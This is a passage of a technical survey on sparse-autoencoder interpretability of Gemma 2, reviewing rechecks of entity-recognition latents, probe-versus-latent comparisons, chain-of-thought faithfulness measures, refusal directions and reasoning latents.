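Matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries that share a seed are less convincing, partly because both dictionaries could have stayed close to the same random starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues found that after a tenth of the training, many decoder directions in one of their JumpReLU dictionaries still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting points. That tenth was only 50 million tokens, and Gemma Scope trained for far longer, so the effect is probably smaller there.

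### Good labels on an untrained model

Another control, which Gerasimov and colleagues applied to GPT-2, randomizes the language model's weights and trains the SAE normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A language model then labeled each latent and used the label to predict which tokens activate it. In the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained one. Scores fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector at the input, which destroyed the link between words and activations.

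The likely explanation is that a random network still passes on the identity of its input words, so an SAE can find latents for single words, and these are easy to label. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the spread is the entropy

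$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that fires only on "patient" and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight different words. It rose with depth in the trained models, but was generally lower in the random ones and didn't rise in the same way.

These experiments didn't include Gemma 2, but the entropy check takes minutes to run on it. If the medicine latent gets nearly all its activation from one word, it shows little more than that the word was in the text, even if its label is good. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent represents a concept, since a latent that fires on unrelated tokens also has high entropy.

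### Fifty latents against one probe

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes a case of disagreement between methods on Gemma 2. An agent with a workspace of three items received a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and had to either act or ask a question. The requests came in pairs with identical wording, and only the workspace determined whether a request was clear or ambiguous. The 2B chat model asked an unnecessary question on about 90 percent of the clear requests.

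They trained one probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous and another to predict whether the model was about to ask a question. At layer 21, they repeated both tests with latents from a 16k Gemma Scope dictionary. Ten latents matched the probe's nearly perfect AUC for predicting a question. For detecting ambiguity, fifty latents reached an AUC of only 0.80, while the probe reached 0.99. This means the latents misrank one in five pairs of a clear and an ambiguous request, compared with one in a hundred for the probe.

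The dictionary may still have a latent for ambiguity, because the test setting was unfavorable to the dictionary. It came from the base model, and both readings used the last formatting token of a chat prompt, which rarely appears in the base model's inputs. In a quick check on five prompts, the normalized reconstruction error was 0.87 at that token and 0.34 on ordinary content. The information could also be present but spread over more than fifty latents.

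One could separate these explanations by training the same dense probe on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and, separately, on the error $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If the probe still reaches 0.99 on the reconstruction, the dictionary keeps the information but spreads it across many latents. If the probe succeeds only on the error, the dictionary loses the information.

The patching results weaken the case for judging other methods against the probe. Moving the ambiguity reading firmly to "clear" removed none of 76 unnecessary questions, and moving it to "ambiguous" on requests where the model had acted produced a question in only 1 of 12 cases. So the probe detects something that the model represents but apparently doesn't use when deciding whether to ask. For explaining why the model asks, missing that representation matters less than the gap between 0.80 and 0.99 suggests.

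Where both methods predicted the coming question well, their causal effects were also similar. Moving the probe's direction to its typical value for requests where the model acted stopped 9 of 76 questions, and clamping the ten latents in the same way stopped 7 of 78. A much stronger push along the probe direction stopped 83 percent, but Zavattari and colleagues didn't try the latents at that strength, so this result is not evidence that the dense direction controls the behavior better.

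A direction for response style did far better, stopping all 76 questions at the milder dose. It was the difference of means between prompts that told the model always to ask and prompts that told it never to ask. Part of its advantage may come from a larger push, because each push was scaled to that direction's own gap between classes. The dictionary helped to show that style and decision are connected, because their top 50 latents had 19 in common, where chance would give 0.15. Clamping only the latents specific to the decision stopped no questions.

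### Should the dense method be the reference?

A dense probe is a better test than SAE latents of whether information is present, because it uses the whole activation, including what the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and doesn't depend on a dictionary's seed, width or L0. An SAE latent is a linear function of the activation with a threshold, so a linear probe could in principle copy any single latent's encoder and rank prompts at least as well. If one latent beats the probe at the same token on new prompts, the probe probably had too little training data or too much regularization. A combination of several latents can legitimately beat the probe, because the thresholds make the combination nonlinear. When the probe succeeds and the latents fail, the most likely cause is the dictionary.

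However, a probe can pick up a flaw in the prompts, and even an accurate probe may detect something the model doesn't use, as the ambiguity probe apparently did. A probe also needs labels, so it can only confirm concepts somebody has already thought of, whereas an SAE can find unexpected ones. An SAE can also show that a dense direction mixes several things, as with asking and style.

A claim about behavior should therefore be tested by intervention, with the dense direction as one of several candidates. If adding the medicine latent's decoder direction and adding the difference of means both make the model write about dosages, at similar strengths and on new prompts, the claim no longer depends on the dictionary. If only the difference of means works, the claim about behavior still holds, but the claim about the latent is in doubt. If only the latent works, the researcher should check her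 prompts first, because a flaw in them directly distorts the difference of means but not the latent's decoder direction, which was fixed before she wrote them.

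## Do the entity-recognition latents of Gemma 2 survive rechecking?

One of the best-known findings made with Gemma Scope is that Gemma 2 seems to represent whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported two latents in the 2B model. One fires on people, movies, cities and songs that the model can state correct facts about, and the other fires on those it can't. Steering with the second latent made the chat model decline to answer nearly every question. This matters for hallucination, in which a model makes up an answer. Other groups have since repeated parts of the work, and the most thorough recheck is *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026).

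### How the search worked

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the base models complete sentences about their attributes, such as a movie's director. They labeled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They accept that these labels are rough, because a model can get attributes right by guessing, or can have learned about an entity but get the few tested attributes wrong.

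They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. Latent $j$ at layer $l$ gets a separation score, which is the share of known entities on which it fires minus the share of unknown ones:

$$s^{\text{known}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$$

The score for unknown entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find latents that work for every type of entity $t$, they ranked each latent by its worst score over the four types:

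$$\text{known-entity latent} = \arg\max_{l,j}\;\min_t\; s^{\text{known},t}_{l,j}$$

Under this rule, a latent that scores 0.7 on players but 0.05 on songs counts as 0.05 and ranks below one that scores 0.4 on all four types. The selection also excluded latents that fire on more than 2 percent of random text tokens. The top-ranked latents in the 2B model were latent 7957 at layer 13 for known entities and latent 11898 at layer 15 for unknown ones. The best scores rose with depth until about layer 9 and then leveled off. The latents that worked across all four types were also in the middle layers.

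Choosing these two latents from more than 400,000 probably inflated their scores somewhat, but both also work on new names. On 800 held-out entities, Che and Li measured an AUC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. The second figure is modest, and an on/off latent would reach it by firing on 60 percent of unknown entities and 11 percent of known ones. Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 283 songs released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The known-entity latent fired on only 6 percent of them, as it should, but the unknown-entity latent fired on just 53 percent.

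A simpler explanation is that the latents track how predictable a token is, since the end of a famous name is easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found a correlation of 0.067 between the known-entity latent's activation and the token's probability, and no correlation for the unknown-entity latent. They call these correlations negligible, but the known-entity latent fires on only 0.6 percent of tokens, which keeps any correlation small. If the latent were simply on or off, 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on have an average probability 0.87 standard deviations above the rest. The test is therefore fairly good evidence against this explanation for the unknown-entity latent, but not for the known-entity one. Comparing only the last tokens of names would be a better test.

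### Which dictionary are the latents in?

The layer numbering can mislead anyone repeating this work. Che and Li explain that "layer 15" here means the residual stream going into layer 15, which Gemma Scope files as the output of layer 14. Neuronpedia therefore lists latent 11898 in the 16k dictionary for layer 14, with an L0 of 84. Its automatic label, "proper nouns and names associated with various individuals and entities", doesn't mention that the latent responds more strongly to unfamiliar names. In the layer 12 dictionary, the latent with the same number has a label about medical conditions.

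By the same convention, the known-entity latent at "layer 13" is probably in Gemma Scope's layer 12 dictionary. Ferrando and colleagues also list the SAEs for the 9B chat model at layers 10, 21 and 32, while Gemma Scope has them at 9, 20 and 31, which is further evidence of the shift. A layer 12 location would make rechecking easier, because the 2B model has by far the most dictionaries at that layer.

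### The original steering result

Ferrando and colleagues steered the 2B chat model by adding a latent's decoder direction, scaled by 400 to 550, which made it about twice as long as the residual stream vector. They added it at the last token of the name and at the formatting tokens that end the instruction. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. They detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss without steering.

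They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model relies on the direction, because it removes the direction instead of adding a very large amount of it. But the edit acts at every layer and token, so it doesn't show that refusals depend on the latent's activation on the name.

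Finally, they found that the attention heads that carry facts about an entity to the end of the sentence attend more to known names. In the 2B model, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced that attention significantly more than steering with nine of ten random latents did. In the 9B model, the top unknown-entity latent had a significantly larger effect than only one of ten random latents, while the second-ranked latent had a significantly larger effect than nine. So even within one dictionary, the result can depend on which of two similar latents one steers with.

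### What the original study varied

Ferrando and colleagues searched every layer and repeated the search on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama. The layer profile was similar in all three models. Steering with the unknown-entity latent also increased refusals in the two larger models, though less than in the 2B model, but the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals in Llama. These results are decent evidence that the search finds something real, because a different team trained the Llama Scope dictionaries with a different recipe.

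But each model had only one dictionary per layer. The Gemma dictionaries had Neuronpedia's default sparsity, and the paper reports no second width, second L0 or retrained dictionary in its main text or appendices. The Llama result doesn't replace these checks, because it changes the model along with the dictionary and involves different latents. The first half of the layer profile also coincides with large jumps in default L0 between layers 0 and 5.

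### Labels for single facts

Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, recalculated the separation scores on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with a different definition of knowledge. They labeled single facts, because a model often knows one thing about an entity and not another, as was the case for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities in their data. They also read activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, instead of at the entity's name.

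For the 2B model, there were 7,380 known facts and 7,268 "forgotten" ones. A fact counted as known if more of the answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens than in the least likely 30 percent of its vocabulary. This criterion is generous, since an answer ranked 400th counts as known even though the model would almost never give it.

They selected new latents and did not test 7957 or 11898. The scores for known facts were highest at about layers 6 to 14, while those for forgotten facts were lower and more variable. This roughly matches the original profile, though the labels and token were different.

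They also trained linear probes, which on the 2B model had an average AUC of 0.896 on test facts and leveled off at about 82 percent accuracy from layer 5. The information may therefore be available several layers before a single latent captures it best. Putting quotation marks around the name reduced accuracy only slightly, to about 80 percent, but putting other facts about the same entity before the question reduced it to 65 percent, so the probes partly depend on the form of the prompt.

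A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, used Gemma Scope's transcoders instead. It reports 106 latents that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the invented names. They were most common in layers 4 to 10. Removing all 106 changed the model's prediction by 1.8 percent, while removing random sets of 535 latents changed it by 7.0 percent. The post concludes that the shared latents are not the mechanism, but the comparison doesn't support this, because the shared latents had a slightly larger effect per latent. With so few names, many of the 106 may also have fit this pattern by chance.

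### Steering within the latent's natural range

Che and Li first repeated the published steering at the lower end of the original range, on 400 questions about unknown entities. Abstention, which covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and statements that the entity doesn't exist, rose from 33 to 79 percent. The increase was similar for all four entity types. They had an OpenAI model classify the answers and checked its labels against those of two human annotators. When they scored the same answers with the original phrase search, the steered rate was 92 percent, so part of the original rate of nearly 100 percent came from the scoring rule.

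They then asked how far this steering pushes the latent. Adding 400 units of the decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ doesn't raise the latent's value by 400, because its encoder direction $\mathbf{w}$ is at an angle to its decoder direction. The increase is

$$400\;\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d} \approx 400 \times 0.2825 = 113$$

At the last token of an unknown name, the latent's value before thresholding is typically 4.8, so steering raises it to about 118. The highest value on any of 400 unedited questions was 31.7.

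In the main test, they asked 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the latent to a chosen value only at the last token of each entity's name.

| Latent 11898 at the name | Value | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 4.8 | 37.0% |
| High end of the natural range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the published steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

Only the extreme value had a clear effect. The natural value, which is near the 95th percentile of the latent's own activations, made almost no difference (+1.5 points, 95% interval −1.2 to 4.2).

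Even that effect was only 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering. The published method pushes the latent just as far at the name but also steers the formatting tokens after it, so about three quarters of its effect seems to depend on those later tokens. Ferrando and colleagues chose the latent for its behavior on names, which is little evidence of what the same direction does at the end of an instruction.

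### Does the known-entity latent carry the knowledge?

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent using entities that people call by both a common name and a rare one, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F. On 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name, which also raises the latent's activation. If the latent is responsible for this gain, setting it to its common-name value in the rare-name question should improve the answers.

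The latent did not improve accuracy, which changed by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6). Copying the whole residual stream vector at the same token and layer recovered nearly all of the gain (10.6 points). The negative result for the latent is convincing because the model could use the information at that token and layer. However, this result concerns factual accuracy, while the original steering claim was about refusal.

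To check their method, they fitted a direction for refusal from prompts that told the model either to answer or to refuse. Moving the value along this direction to its usual level for refusal raised refusals by 29 points, so an edit within the natural range can have a large effect. However, they made this edit at the last token of the prompt, where it can affect the answer more directly than an edit at the name.

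### Swapping values between known and unknown names

Che and Li also matched 148 questions about known entities with 148 similar ones about unknown entities. The chat model abstained on 45 of the first set and 86 of the second, a difference of 41 that any explanation of abstention has to account for. Let $Y(q, z)$ be the abstention rate on questions of type $q$ (known $K$ or unknown $U$) when the latent has the value $z$ it takes on one of the two types. Installation puts the unknown value into the known question, and removal does the reverse:

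$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(K, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(U, z_U) - Y(U, z_K)}{Y(U, z_U) - Y(K, z_K)}$$

A value of 1 means the swap accounts for the whole difference. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value added 5 abstentions, so its fraction is 5/41, or 0.12.

In a third test, called rescue, they edited an earlier layer to reduce abstention, then restored the representation at the later layer and measured how much of the lost abstention returned. They ran this test on dense directions, each the difference between the mean activations on known and unknown names, but not on the two latents. The table gives the fractions recovered, with 95 percent intervals.

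| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | – |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | – |
| Gemma, dense direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama, dense direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
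| Pythia, 147 grammar latents | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

The last row shows that SAE latents can pass. Other researchers had linked a set of 147 latents, from six places in the small model Pythia 70M, to the choice between singular and plural verbs. Che and Li tested them on nouns that had not been used to choose the latents. The values in the row are for writing along the decoder directions. A second method, which matched the requested activations more exactly, lowered installation to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. But a large group of latents is a much easier case than one latent out of the roughly 84 active on a typical token.

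For the two Gemma latents, every interval includes zero, but the intervals are wide, and each latent could still account for a quarter to two fifths of the difference. The test with fixed values narrows this down for the unknown-entity latent. That test typically raised the latent by about 11 units, more than twice the average difference of 4.6 between matched known and unknown names, yet abstention rose by at most about 4 points. The questions were all about unknown names, so known names might respond differently. The best hint that either latent contributes is the known-entity latent's removal fraction of 0.20.

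### Opposite results for the dense directions

In Gemma, removing the dense direction eliminated 61 percent of the difference, far more than removing either latent did. So something at the name matters for abstention, and the two published latents capture only a small part of it. But installing the direction transferred only 27 percent of the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it transferred 89 percent and removing it eliminated only 7 percent.

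Redundancy can produce this kind of asymmetry. If a model abstains when either of two signals is present, adding one is enough to make it abstain, while removing one changes little because the other remains, as in Llama. If the model needs both signals, removing one stops it from abstaining and adding one isn't enough, as in Gemma. This explanation also fits the low rescue value in Gemma, since the earlier edit could disrupt both signals and the rescue restores only one. It fits Llama less well, because restoring one signal should have recovered most of the lost abstention but recovered only 26 percent.

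The same issue limits what we can conclude from the weak effects of removing the latents. When Che and Li removed the refusal direction at one token and layer, refusals fell by 6 points, compared with 45 points when they removed it at every layer and token. So the original weight edit, which acted everywhere at once, could reduce refusals sharply even if removing the latent at the name does little. Che and Li did not repeat that edit, and its original result remains the main evidence that the model relies on the unknown-entity direction somewhere.

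### Two further audits from 2026

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) found another latent in the 2B chat model that detects unfamiliar names but doesn't control refusal. Latent 15356 at layer 22 fired on 88 percent of invented entities and on no real ones. Multiplying its activation by up to 50 left refusals unchanged. This finding doesn't contradict the original steering result, because it concerns a different latent at a much later layer. The attention heads that retrieve facts about the entity are around layers 18 and 20, so an edit at layer 22 comes too late to affect them.

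The invented names were also easy to tell from real ones. Many were like "Norlandia", and the length of a name's input embedding was enough to classify 83 percent of entities correctly. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but some of that success probably reflects the invented names' odd spelling.

Galeone and colleagues' main result is that the direction for detecting fake entities is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusing, with a cosine of 0.12 in the 2B model and 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They built both directions by hand from the model's output vectors for a few words, using overlapping word lists. "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" has opposite signs. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The agreement between models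 may therefore come mostly from using the same word lists. The failed interventions are better evidence that a direction can detect fake entities without controlling refusals. Adding a difference-of-means direction that separated the two groups perfectly even reduced refusals.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search on a much larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a TopK dictionary. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, against 0.887 for a linear probe. Steering with it had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 latents together had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones, but it raised wrong answers about known entities from 62 to 77 percent and reduced correct ones from 8 percent to none. Without this check of the answers, the comparison with random latents would have looked like a success. The audit supports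 detection in a new model family, but it can't show whether the Gemma steering result depends on its dictionary.

### Detection, control and use

Each recheck tested something different:

| Choice | Who changed it | Same two latents? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Ferrando and colleagues, Tamoyan and colleagues | No, new search |
| Model, with its own dictionary | Ferrando and colleagues, Vicentino | No, new search |
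| Probe or dense direction | Tamoyan and colleagues, Galeone and colleagues, Che and Li | No dictionary |
| Intervention | Che and Li | Yes |
| Width, L0 or training run for the same model | None of them | – |

The detection claim holds up well as a claim about directions in Gemma 2's activations. Several methods can read from the middle layers whether the model recognizes an entity. The two latents also detect this on new names, though the unknown-entity latent misses many. It is unknown whether another Gemma dictionary would contain similar latents.

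The steering result has also held up, in a weaker form. Steering with the unknown-entity latent makes the 2B chat model abstain much more often, but only at strengths far beyond the latent's natural range, and most of the effect seems to need edits to later tokens. The latent's decoder direction therefore works as a steering vector, but this doesn't show that its normal activation causes normal refusals.

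The evidence on whether the model uses these latents in normal operation is mostly negative. Neither latent's ordinary activation at the name explains much about when the model abstains, and the known-entity latent doesn't explain why common names lead to better answers. The latents may still make a small contribution, and the same directions may play a role at other tokens. But the strong claim that one latent works as the model's switch between answering and declining has failed.

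### The missing test

Che and Li changed the intervention but used the same dictionary, so their negative result depends on that dictionary as much as the original positive result did. If the 16k dictionary splits the concept across several latents or tilts its direction towards other features, a latent in another dictionary might carry much more of the difference.

The next step is to repeat the whole selection, with the same entities and labels, in three other sets of dictionaries: Gemma Scope's 65k dictionaries, its 16k dictionaries at another L0, and a set from an independent training run. The third set is the most important because the first two share a random seed with the originals. Chanin's Matryoshka SAEs or the SAEBench dictionaries at layer 12 could serve as the third set.

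Besides applying the selection rule, one should record the best latent for each entity type and test the four together. In a wider dictionary, the unknown-entity latent could split into separate latents for unknown players, movies, cities and songs. Each might be excellent for its own type, but its worst score over the four types would be close to zero, so they would all fail the selection rule and the finding would seem to have vanished. Absorption could cause a similar problem for the known-entity latent if a wide dictionary has a latent just for Michael Jordan.

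As with any repeated search, the researcher should set a threshold for failure in advance. She should also repeat Che and Li's swaps with the new latents, alone and in groups. If they all transfer as little as the originals, the idea that a single recognition latent controls abstention is probably wrong for Gemma 2. If a latent from an independent dictionary transfers half the difference, the first dictionary was the problem, and the original interpretation is worth reconsidering.

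## Which other findings about Gemma 2 have been rechecked?

The measure of how faithfully Gemma 2 explains its answers has been repeated with other dictionaries for the same model, but the finding about entity-recognition latents has not yet been. Studies of refusal and reasoning kept the same dictionary and changed the layer, the type of prompt, or the text expected to activate a latent.

### Chain-of-thought faithfulness

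A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It is faithful if it reflects what actually leads the model to the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tried to measure this from the inside. They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once with the chain of thought in front of the answer, and kept the questions where both runs gave the same answer. In both runs they recorded which latents were active at the answer position. Then they subtracted the contribution of the latents active in both runs from the direct run, and measured how far the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$ fell:

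$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) - P\Big(\hat{y} \;\Big|\; \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at the answer position and $S$ is the set of shared latents. A large $\Delta p$ means the direct answer depends on latents that the chain of thought also activates. Wang and colleagues take that as evidence of faithfulness.

Their baseline was Gemma Scope's 16k residual stream dictionaries, with an L0 of about 105 for the 2B model and 129 for the 9B. They changed one setting at a time. The wider dictionaries had 65k latents for the 2B model and 131k for the 9B, at the same nominal L0. The sparser ones had 16k latents and an L0 of 46 or 50. The table gives the average $\Delta p$ and, after each change, the correlation $r$ with the baseline across individual questions. LogiQA tests logic, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy test school science, and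 GSM8K has arithmetic word problems.

| Model and questions | Baseline | Wider | $r$ | Sparser | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, LogiQA | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.91 | 0.191 | 0.86 |
| 2B, OpenbookQA | 0.307 | 0.283 | 0.89 | 0.281 | 0.90 |
| 2B, ARC-Easy | 0.509 | 0.490 | 0.80 | 0.479 | 0.82 |
| 2B, GSM8K | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.89 | 0.129 | 0.87 |
| 9B, LogiQA | 0.366 | 0.340 | 0.88 | 0.350 | 0.92 |
| 9B, OpenbookQA | 0.613 | 0.567 | 0.87 | 0.595 | 0.91 |
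| 9B, ARC-Easy | 0.822 | 0.765 | 0.83 | 0.798 | 0.80 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 0.132 | 0.115 | 0.84 | 0.123 | 0.86 |

The averages are largely stable. All 16 changes lowered $\Delta p$, which is too regular to be noise, but only by 3 to 13 percent. The profile across layers also kept its general shape in the 2B model, with the baseline slightly higher at layers 15 to 20.

Verdicts on single questions are less reliable. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.80 would mean that about one in five questions above the median in one dictionary falls below the median in the other, and a correlation of 0.92 would mean about one in eight. We can therefore say with some confidence that the 9B model scores higher on ARC-Easy than on LogiQA, but with less confidence that a particular answer had a faithful explanation.

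The correlations also make the method look somewhat better than it is. The first term of $\Delta p$, the original probability of the answer, doesn't depend on the dictionary. On ARC-Easy the 9B model has an average $\Delta p$ of 0.82, so the probability left after the removal is at most 0.18 on average. If this remainder is close to zero for every dictionary, $\Delta p$ mostly measures the model's original confidence, and the values from two dictionaries will correlate whatever their latents are. Dividing $\Delta p$ by the original probability would remove this effect.

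A simpler measure from the same study, the number of latents active in both runs as a share of those active in either, was more sensitive. The wider dictionary lowered this share in all eight comparisons, and the sparser one raised it in all eight. For the 9B model on LogiQA, the share was 0.47 at baseline, 0.45 in the wider dictionary and 0.53 in the sparser one. Its correlations across questions went as low as 0.58. The overlap between the two runs therefore depends partly on the dictionary.

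All of these dictionaries share Gemma Scope's random seed, so dictionaries trained with another recipe would be a harder test. The individual latents haven't been tested this way. In a worked example about a Chinese folk art question, Wang and colleagues describe latent 10504 at layer 11 of the 9B model as responding to Chinese names in Latin letters. They took this and the other labeled examples only from 16k dictionaries.

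### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether this holds when models refuse for different reasons. They sorted prompts into 11 categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed the difference between the mean activations on those prompts and on harmless ones, at layer 20 of the 9B chat model.

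The directions were clearly different. Most pairs had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular. They fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for requests the model can't answer because it lacks an ability or some information. Sampling noise doesn't seem to explain the differences, since directions from repeated samples of the same category had average cosines of at least 0.97. (That figure is a little generous for the small categories. Hate speech has at most 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.)

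The directions also produce refusals that give different reasons. When Joad and colleagues added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 test refusals cited the model's own limits, while all 25 cited safety or ethics when they added the direction for professional advice.

Joad and colleagues next looked for latents behind these directions in the 16k chat-model dictionaries at layers 9, 20 and 31. They read the activations at the last token before the response and ranked latents by the separation score from the entity-recognition work. Here, that score is the share of refused prompts on which a latent fires minus the share of answered harmless prompts on which it fires. They kept the top 1,000 latents for each of the 11 categories. Between 878 and 893 latents, depending on the layer, were in all 11 lists, and Joad and colleagues conclude that refusal has a core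 of shared latents.

That overlap is so large that it may have another explanation. Probably only a hundred or so latents are active at that token on any one prompt, and the token is the same every time. A list of 1,000 may therefore include many latents that never fire there and have a score of exactly zero. If the software orders such ties by latent number, the same latents will fill up every list. The 11 lists together contain only about 1,200 different latents, as one would expect in that case. Most of the categories also share one pool of harmless prompts, so a latent that happens to be silent on that pool has an advantage in all of those categories.

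The top of the rankings provides better evidence for a shared core. Joad and colleagues list seven latents that recur among the top ten in different settings. But the descriptions of these latents evidently depend a good deal on which prompts the labeler is given. A language model described latent 7137 as detecting requests with missing input when given prompts from all the datasets, requests for malware when given only crime prompts, and requests to transcribe attached media when given only unsupported requests.

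Latents and dense directions agree within a category. For each prompt, Joad and colleagues added up the contributions of the top-ranked refusal latents and compared the sum with the dense direction for the prompt's category. The average cosine was between 0.85 and 0.97. Different categories can still have different directions. Suppose two dense directions have a cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees apart), and each sum of latents has a cosine of 0.97 with its own direction (about 14 degrees apart). Then the two sums are still at least about 32 degrees apart. For the sums to differ this much, either the shared latents must be active in different proportions, or latents specific to a category must contribute a good part of the sum.

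Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the 2B chat model with dictionaries trained on the base model. They give the dictionary width as 32 times that of the residual stream, but the closest Gemma Scope dictionaries, the 65k ones, are 28 times as wide. At each layer they took the ten latents whose decoder directions were closest to a dense refusal direction. They pooled these across layers and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effect on the first word of the response. They did this separately for seven categories of harmful request.

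Seven latents were in all seven sets. Chance doesn't explain this overlap, because seven random draws of 20 from the same 260 candidates (ten at each of 26 layers) would almost never have even one latent in common. But the overlap isn't evidence that refusal latents lie along the single dense direction, because the method selects only latents that do. Yeo and colleagues interpret the seven shared latents as representing refusal and the others as representing kinds of harm. The activation of the refusal latents depended partly on the harm latents, which suggests that the model represents the harm first.

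Yeo and colleagues also report a case where a few latents outperformed a probe trained on the whole activation. They trained both classifiers on plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that the model had answered. A classifier that tracks refusal should group these with the harmless requests. The shared latents did so for 85 percent of them and the dense probe for 52 percent. The comparison favors the latents because they had been selected for refusal, while harm and refusal nearly always occurred together in the probe's training data. Projecting the activation onto the dense refusal direction would have been a fairer comparison.

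Together, the two studies support the broad claim that Gemma 2 has a region of the residual stream that matters for refusal in general, and that different reasons for refusing occupy different parts of it. The recurrence of particular latents has been tested only across categories within one dictionary. Neither study reports comparing widths, sparsities or training runs, and the latents in one study can't be matched with those in the other because the models are different sizes. The 9B findings would be easy to recheck, since Gemma Scope has dictionaries of width 131k for the chat model at the same three layers.

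### Reasoning latents

Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and picking the latents whose activations differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to falsify the claim that these latents capture reasoning. For Gemma 2, they varied the text but used only one 16k dictionary per model, at layer 13 of the 2B and layer 21 of the 9B.

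They ranked latents by a standardized difference, which is the difference in a latent's mean peak activation between the two kinds of text, divided by the pooled standard deviation. They took up to 100 candidates for each of two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and the other of general questions. Then they inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activate each candidate into ordinary text. If this alone raises the activation, the latent may detect only those words. The table counts candidates by the size of the rise, where 0.8 standard deviations or more is large, 0.5 medium and 0.2 small.

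| Model and dataset | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, mathematics | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |
| 2B, general questions | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |
| 9B, mathematics | 6 | 7 | 23 | 42 |
| 9B, general questions | 6 | 4 | 33 | 57 |

Gemma 2 did fairly well on this test. At most six of every 100 candidates showed a large rise, compared with between 23 and 66 in the Gemma 3 models, so single words explain few of Gemma 2's candidates.

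Ma and colleagues put the remaining candidates through a harder test. For each one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detects, wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning so that it should no longer activate the latent. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if it raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on the reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. Gemini classified none of the 40 latents tested per model as a genuine reasoning latent. It was highly confident in that verdict for 36 latents in the 2B model and 34 in the 9B. Typical alternative explanations were formal academic style, phrases that announce a plan, and technical vocabulary.

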